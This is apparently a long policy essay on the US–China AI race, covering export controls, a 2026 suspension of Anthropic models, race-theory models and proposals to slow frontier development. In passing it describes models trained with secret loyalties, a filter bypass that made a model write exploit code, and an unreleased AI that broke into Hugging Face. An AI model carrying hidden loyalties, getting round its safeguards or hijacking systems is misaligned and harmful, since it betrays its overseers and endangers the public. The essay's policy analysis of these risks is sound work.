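Xinjiang is harder to reconcile with the forecast. Anthropic cites it as an example of repression that people alone could not have achieved, and the region's authorities did combine facial recognition, biometric records and phone monitoring. But they also advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year from August 2016, according to a count by Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy towards minorities. China's most heavily automated surveillance thus came with more enforcers. More capable AI and robots might reduce the need for them, but no government has yet shown this.

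A government also doesn't need to lead in AI to use it against its own citizens. A police force that wants to read private messages can use a model six months behind the frontier, and Chinese police already have such models. Keeping China behind would delay each improvement by some months, which would help if AI that can replace soldiers turns out to be dangerous within that time, but it would not protect Chinese citizens for long. A lead is more useful against threats between states, because one side's advantage there depends on what the other has.

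### Coups in democracies

The enforcer argument also applies to governments and companies in democracies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI able to replace those others would let a very small group take over even an established democracy.

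They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally and ignore the law. A company executive or a spy could train a secret loyalty into a model that other institutions then adopt. A few people at a lab or in government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or hack opponents.

Needing fewer people makes a conspiracy easier to hide as well as easier to staff. Suppose each participant has a 1 percent chance of exposing a plot, independently of the others. A plot with n people then stays secret with probability

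0.99ⁿ

or 37 percent for 100 people and 90 percent for ten. The 1 percent is invented, and in reality one person's doubts often spread to others, but the advantage of a small group does not depend on the exact number.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions to have access to the best systems. These safeguards are easier to set up where courts and legislatures can enforce them against a government. This is the best reason to prefer a democratic lead in AI. It is a weaker reason to race for that lead, because audits take time and keeping a model secret from a foreign rival can also hide it from domestic oversight.

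Anthropic says that "democratically elected governments" should be responsible for the rules on AI. An American lead would put the leading developers under the laws of a country with elections and a free press. It would not ensure that Congress passed adequate rules, that a president followed them, or that a lab's executives told the public what their best model could do, and it would not stop companies from selling to dictators. Of the 23 American companies in the export study's data, three had announced bans on some surveillance sales. IBM's ban depended on the type of regime, Microsoft's covered sales to police departments, and Google's covered sales to all governments.

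Some defenders of a democratic lead overlook these gaps, but critics can also overstate how similar the two systems are. In the United States, a company can sue the government, a newspaper can publish a leak, and voters can remove a president. China has no dependable equivalent of these protections. Davidson and colleagues ask whether they would survive AI that made officials and soldiers unnecessary, and nobody can answer that from past cases.

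### What Beijing wants and how far it controls its labs

China's published plans are mainly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumer services, welfare and government. It set a target for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but did not make clear how officials should measure this. The plan supports Chan's view that Beijing puts widespread use of AI before AGI.

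The plan would spread AI through public administration and security as well as factories and clinics, so it could still do harm. But it is poor evidence of an attempt to dominate the world. Published plans cannot show whether there is such an attempt, since a government would not announce a secret military programme in one.

Anthropic describes Chinese labs as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control". The jurisdiction is beyond dispute, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. The state can also act through ownership. In 2021 a government-backed fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Regulators can also punish a company that displeases them. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in October 2020, they halted the record share sale of its affiliate Ant Group, and he disappeared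 from public view for about three months.

Day-to-day control is looser. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies that choose their own designs. Despite official pressure to use Chinese chips, ByteDance and Alibaba tried to get Nvidia chips for data centres abroad. Beijing has also had to use subsidies and contracts to get the technology it wants, which would be unnecessary if it could order companies to innovate.

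That freedom lasts only as long as the Party allows it. If Beijing decided a model was vital to the army, a Chinese lab could not count on an independent court to protect it. Foreign governments therefore have good reason to assume that the Chinese state can get any model a Chinese lab has, even one built for ordinary customers.

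## Government restrictions on access to models, and the countries that depend on them

The US government can also restrict access to American labs' models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners everywhere from using Anthropic's two newest models, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

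On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department did not publish the letter, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives a detailed legal account. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

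The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The technique made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, by then a former White House official, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and the flaws minor and already known. It later reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if this finding is right, the ban did not keep that ability from Chinese hackers.

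Officials may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for selected American organisations, so foreign partners still lacked access after the legal ban ended.

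Anthropic made concessions. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future frontier models, along with staff and computing power to test them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce". Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

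### Chips, weights and running models

The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters that impose a licence requirement at once, and it has used them to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, since it covered all foreigners, Canadians as well as Russians. Lawyers also described the letter as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

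Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous answers, and on any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are an identifiable file. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly have shut out the company's foreign researchers, including some needed to fix the fault. An answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might also count as controlled technology.

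A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify because it is doubtful that remote use counts as an export. BIS's later rule on rented chips has the same problem. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but the controls ended so quickly that a court may never rule on the question.

Foreign users can lose access to a closed model within hours, because it runs on servers its developer controls or supplies. Chip restrictions act more slowly. If Washington stopped selling chips to France, French data centres could keep using the ones they had and would fall behind over several years. No government can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that customers who had bought access through the big cloud companies lost it too, because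 the order bound Anthropic whichever platform sold the service. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies could also be affected through software that used Fable 5 in the background.

The episode shows that the US government can cut off allied users almost at once without publishing its criteria. It is weak evidence that Washington would do this to put pressure on an ally, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic and the ban harmed American customers just as much. That harm also gave the government a reason to settle. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could spare Americans and would be easier to keep in place. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown it works.

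### Whether the ban helped China

France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued that improvised controls like these could help China by giving customers a reason to look for other suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries that turn away from American AI will choose Chinese products.

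Chinese models' share of business traffic on OpenRouter rose sharply that year. However, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that Chinese labs released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2 within days of the ban. Chinese models were also usually much cheaper. Nobody has separated the effect of the ban from that of better and cheaper models. CEPA claims that China now has a larger share of the global AI market, which fits the data on downloads and routed traffic but not the data on revenue.

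Woodward and Rogoyski compare the ban with American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why allies may want an alternative even if they never lose access again, but it understates the difficulty. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a frontier model is out of date within months, so a country that built one would have to keep paying to replace it.

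### Britain's options

Britain is a good test of what a middle-sized country can do. It is rich and has excellent researchers, but it hosts no independent frontier lab, because Google's parent company owns London-based DeepMind. British customers lost access to Fable 5 even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before its release.

Buying American models gives Britain the best systems available without the cost of training them. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate for advance consultation, exemptions for allies and published criteria for restrictions. Such promises would help against a hasty order like the one in June, but less in a serious dispute with Washington. Access can also come with political conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United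 States.

**Running Chinese open weights at home** is cheap by comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, so the smallest recommended installation would cost about

64 × $30,000 = $1.9 million to 64 × $50,000 = $3.2 million

A service for the whole government and essential infrastructure would need many more chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the prices above, $100 million would buy 31 to 52 of the smallest installations. K3 was a few months behind the best American models when it was released. No foreign government could switch off a copy of K3 on British servers, but Britain would have to test it for censorship and hidden behaviour.

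**Building a model at home** is possible if Britain accepts being behind. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the same generation as the H800. At the speed DeepSeek reported for each chip, pre-training V3 would take

2,664,000 GPU-hours / 5,448 chips ≈ 489 hours

or about 20 days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about two months. Britain would still need the data, the experiments, the post-training and a team that knew how to do it all, and other scientists need the machine. A British consortium is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026.

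Competing at the frontier would cost far more. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The £2 billion the government has committed to expanding public computing power by 2030 would not buy one 100,000-chip cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite projections that each frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027.

**Pooling resources with other countries** would spread the cost. The European Union (EU) plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, as part of a programme that aims to raise €200 billion. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, slightly fewer than the roughly 550,000 xAI already has at its Colossus 2 site. Europe would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Britain is outside the EU, so it would have to negotiate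 for a share of the computing time.

Britain's best choice is probably to buy American models for everyday use and keep an open-weight model ready on its own servers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a similar combination, with at least two suppliers and regular tests of the switch to the fallback. The US government has likewise told its own national security agencies to use several suppliers and keep control of their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski's paper was not peer reviewed and takes some of its costs from consultants' websites, so its exact figures are uncertain. But running a model costs tens of millions while competing at the frontier costs billions, and that gap is too large for the uncertainty to change the conclusion.

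A British data centre would still need American-designed chips. CNAS found that national data centres mostly move a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. Even so, Britain would be better protected, because losing access to new chips would weaken its service gradually rather than end it at once.

### Beijing's limits on models and start-ups

A Chinese fallback will remain competitive only if Chinese labs keep releasing new weights. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month about limiting foreign access to China's top AI models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The limits could cover closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones, but officials had not settled their scope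 or timing, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups.

Chinese officials reportedly feared that the United States could use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued that China should build its own equivalent. The talks began around the same time as the American ban, so it is unclear whether the ban prompted them.

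Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later in July despite the talks, and Alibaba published those of Qwen3.8-Max in August. These releases are some evidence against an immediate general ban, but Beijing could restrict a later model, especially one as good at hacking as Mythos. The Peterson Institute suggests Beijing might do so if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. Manus, which makes an AI agent, had Chinese founders but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Chinese authorities also investigated whether other AI start-ups that had expanded abroad had broken export law. The Manus order shows that Beijing can still intervene in a start-up that has moved overseas. It is poor evidence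 of how Beijing would treat frontier models, though, because Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models.

### Mistral and other developers outside the two powers

If the US and China both restricted access to their best models, other countries would have to rely on copies they already held and on developers elsewhere. The best-known of these developers is Mistral, a French company founded in 2023 that publishes the weights of many of its models. Its Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, making it close in size to DeepSeek-V3. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

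Mistral has much less money than its American competitors. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026. In CNAS's April 2026 index, all 50 top-ranked models came from the United States or China.

Other developers have narrower aims or political ties of their own. India's government supports Sarvam, which trains models on Indian languages for uses such as health and education. The UAE has produced the open-weight Falcon models, but it is an authoritarian monarchy and depends on American chips.

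A country can therefore avoid American models without choosing an authoritarian supplier, but for now it has to accept a weaker model. This matters little for many jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much defensive security work, such as sorting through system logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. A country that wants a model close to the frontier without relying on an American company currently has to use a Chinese one.

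## Race models and scenarios of a US slowdown

President Trump answered calls for slower AI development in September 2026 by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). David Sacks had already argued that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Competition with China is now the most common objection to slowing down. It assumes that a country that slows down loses its lead, and that losing the lead is worse than the accidents a slower pace might prevent. Game theorists have studied part of this problem by modeling how the closeness of a race affects how careful the racers are.

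### How rivalry reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If it is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
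- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety affects the risk. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

Take two teams that don't know how capable either of them is. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

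se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected score is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each team's expected score would be 0.5, but either could then gain by lowering its own safety level.

With n teams the answer becomes s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

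| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With the importance of capability (µ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

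In the model, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, a result that surprised the researchers. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, and knowing that a rival is close gives the leader a reason to hurry.

The last column matters most for the argument about China, because it shows what a lead is worth. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking doesn't pay:

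s = Δ/e

In the model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity has a safety level of 0.3. Doubling the lead raises safety to 0.6, as supporters of a large American lead would expect, but halving the enmity has the same effect. A lead equal to the enmity, e, is enough for full safety.

### Laggards and sabotage

In this model, when teams know their own capability, the most capable one always wins, so a reckless laggard never causes the disaster. Later work, such as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), looks separately at leading and lagging states. A state that expects to lose if it is careful has less to lose by gambling. If such gambles sometimes succeed, a wider lead could make the leader more careful but its rival more dangerous.

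A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, models two countries that each choose whether to pause or race. An opinion piece in the New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, summarises it. The result depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure the countries are that the prize exists. In some cases both pause, and in others both race. Sometimes both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the remaining case the leader pauses while the laggard races, which is the outcome American opponents of a slowdown have in mind.

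According to the opinion piece, a laggard in the model stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If so, Washington could achieve more by sharing evidence of danger with Beijing than by adding another export rule. But chips affect the capability gap, which is one of the model's inputs, so they probably make some difference. The model also suggests that Trump's phrase does some harm, because pausing is rational in fewer cases the more each government believes that the winner gets everything.

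Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a data company, at the time. They expect a government that sees a rival about to dominate the world through AI to sabotage the rival's project. It would first secretly corrupt the project's training runs and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the fear of sabotage could deter both sides from racing for dominance.

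If they are right, a country cannot build up a large lead and then use it for safety work, because the lead itself provokes the attack. Aschenbrenner's plan had the same problem. But deterrence also requires each side to know how close the other is, and a data centre where a model is training its successor looks much like one serving customers. Bombing the data centre would not destroy a finished model whose weights are stored elsewhere. Much of the computing power that Chinese labs rent is in Malaysia, so an American attack on it would hit a third country.

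### How well the assumptions fit

The contest resembles the version of the model in which every team knows the others' capabilities. Both countries can tell roughly how far apart they are from benchmarks, although labs hide their unreleased models. Counting teams instead of countries, as the model does, also fits the contest, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep racing one another without China.

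Carelessness may not speed up AI development. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a study for Forethought, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company might have progressed just as quickly by working at a steadier pace.

The assumption that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster fits recent events poorly. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, and no developer had won the race. The race has also had no clear end so far. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model within months, and both companies went on selling. A winner-take-all race becomes realistic only if AI starts improving itself too quickly for followers to catch up.

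### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave that possibility as one of two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

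Amodei does not want to stop training. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
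3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The second step is where China limits the plan. Amodei thinks that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. The arithmetic is simple if a month means a month of progress at the normal speed. Suppose the lead is seven months and American labs work at half speed for a year. They make six months of progress while Chinese labs make 12:

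7 + 6 − 12 = 1 month

Now suppose half of China's progress depends on following American labs. That half slows down too, so Chinese labs make 6 + 3 = 9 months of progress:

7 + 6 − 9 = 4 months

More generally, a slowdown uses up the lead after

lead / ((1 − d) × (1 − v)) months

where v is the American speed as a share of normal and d is the share of Chinese progress that depends on the United States. At half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months if d is zero and 28 months if d is a half.

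Nobody has measured d, and it would probably change during the slowdown. Chinese labs are about seven months behind, so at first they could keep learning from models that American labs built before the slowdown. It would affect them only as they ran out of those models to learn from. The American lead after one year would then be closer to one month than to four.

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the current lead over China. Developing AI at half speed would take two years to produce even a one-year delay, and by his own premise democracies couldn't accept that delay unless their lead grew or China slowed down too.

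He therefore wants to widen the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his measures: no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and an end to unauthorised distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* reports that he expects them to widen the lead significantly over three to five years. The state newspaper also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who calls it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

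The two aims are compatible in principle, since a country can slow down and slow its rival at the same time. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the level of enmity, so if controls double both, the leader is no safer. Beijing could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need. NDTV quotes Chan as saying that American data centres use many Chinese components.

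*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. Amodei can answer that defenders need time to fix flaws before an attacker finds them, as Mythos showed. That is a good argument for keeping a lead in cyber skills, but it does not show that a small lead would bring military domination.

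### Fewer inputs or later releases

ChinaTalk has published the most direct study of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese labs. It uses "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding close behind the leader, to mean everything Chinese labs gain by following American ones, including distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

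In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the government restricts what labs can use, for instance by capping their computing power or limiting how far AI may automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. IFP's estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months allows a rough check. It implies that each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by 3.25 months. A 6.5-month lead would shrink by about half with a 50 percent cut and disappear with a 75 percent cut.

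This check is less useful for limits on automated research. If AI is already speeding up research, such a limit lowers the rate of progress, and the loss grows each month that Chinese labs don't accept a similar limit. Companies could also get round a cap by finding more efficient methods. Amodei admits that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express.

The second scenario lets labs keep building but makes them hold new models back for longer safety tests. If drafting is worth about six months and American labs wait an extra six months before release, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the real gap would probably stay the same and might widen. A delay would also protect the models' coding skills from being copied, which filters do poorly.

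The public gap would look smaller, however, because the best available American model would be older. American labs would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese labs. Release delays would also not prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by a model OpenAI had not released. A lab that keeps its best model to itself for six more months can still use it to build the next one, and fewer outsiders can see what it can do.

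ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China. This is plausible for moderate rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had argued in November 2025 that safety rules would affect the race too little to decide it, partly because a tenfold compute advantage was worth a lead of one to two years. Neither argument supports a slowdown of several years.

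### The lead in computing power

Parrack thinks the American lead in compute deserves more attention than the lead in models. American models are only a few months ahead, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and he expects that advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, so his figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

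If American labs really are that much faster, Chinese labs could have kept pace in recent years only by getting nearly half of their progress (1 − 1/1.9 ≈ 47 percent) from following. That is close to the half assumed in the earlier calculation, though Parrack's 1.9 is a rough guess.

Parrack's version of pacing caps research and leaves companies free to deploy the models they have. He calculates that if China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment. With nine units against one, that is

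(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

If four American labs each matched China's research effort, the ratio would fall to 14, which is still large. He thinks this would let the United States run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. But having more defenders may not make up for using a worse model. In the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI ran, the best American models succeeded far more often than Kimi K3, and China would have the same advantage if its model were better.

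Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. The AI Futures Project estimated that, as of 2024, the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent. These chips were spread across many companies in each country, so Google had only about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the group's scenario, China starts combining its chips in 2026 and puts 10 percent of the world total into one national project, while the leading American company grows to 15 or 20 percent.

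If China pooled its chips, a fivefold US advantage in national compute would shrink to between 1.5 and 2 times when comparing the leading projects. By Parrack's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, American research would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. The leading American project could give up between a third and a half of its compute before losing its speed advantage, compared with about 70 percent if China did not pool its chips.

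The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because they include poor enforcement of chip controls and a quick, almost complete pooling of resources in China. In late 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers were still competing. The chip shares are also old, and IFP and Parrack have since estimated larger American advantages. The forecast is most sensitive to timing. The group expects the decisive period in 2027 and 2028, but accepts that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s, when Chinese factories might make enough good chips.

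### How large a lead is enough

Even a precise estimate of the lead would not settle the policy, because nobody has said how much of it the United States can give up by slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear figure. She thinks the obstacle is psychological. Whenever benchmarks show China behind, people point to something else, such as its engineers, power stations, data, sales, open models or use of AI in industry.

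She asks whether each of these could change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown. She concludes that electricity could not, because chips are the bottleneck and industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power. Nor could data, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content. She argues that people mistake plans for achievements and resources for capabilities, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

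Qian's evidence about Washington comes from conversations on one trip. But Amodei's essay supports her, because he wants the lead to be "as large as possible", a goal no lead can ever meet. Anthropic's paper on 2028 named a target of 12 to 24 months but did not tie any amount of slowing down to it. A more useful commitment would specify both the size of the lead and the amount of slowing down. A 12-month lead, for example, would let the US develop AI at half speed for two years before China caught up, even if China did not slow down at all.

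Automated AI research is the best reply to Qian. The AI Futures Project modelled a situation in which near-superintelligent AIs give a lab the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans. Research speeds up only 25-fold, because experiments still need chips. But at that speed a three-month lead is worth

3 × 25 = 75 months

of ordinary progress, or more than six years. Sacks would then be right that every month counts, and a lead that looks comfortable today could be too small.

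The reply weakens the position of those who use it, because if research may soon speed up 25-fold, the danger of losing control is much greater too, and this is Amodei's main reason for slowing down. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The calculation also assumes that the follower cannot steal the leader's work. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy model weights or methods overnight, and argues that a slower pace would give labs time to secure them.

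### The US–China dialogue

The lead would matter less if the two countries slowed down together. Presidents Trump and Xi took a small step in that direction at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Beijing called the talks an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

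In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) added that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency reported only a more general statement by Xi about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from the market news site BigGo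 Finance, says the leaders did not discuss exactly what superintelligence means.

None of this slows development, because both countries can promise to keep humans involved in military decisions and still train any model they like. Neither can easily check whether the other keeps that promise. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a warm meeting that left the chip disputes unresolved. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

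A real limit on AI development would need verification. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast an AI is improving itself. The article also cites the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were hard to detect. By that precedent, the first limits on AI would cover what outsiders can observe, such as large data centres and chip shipments.

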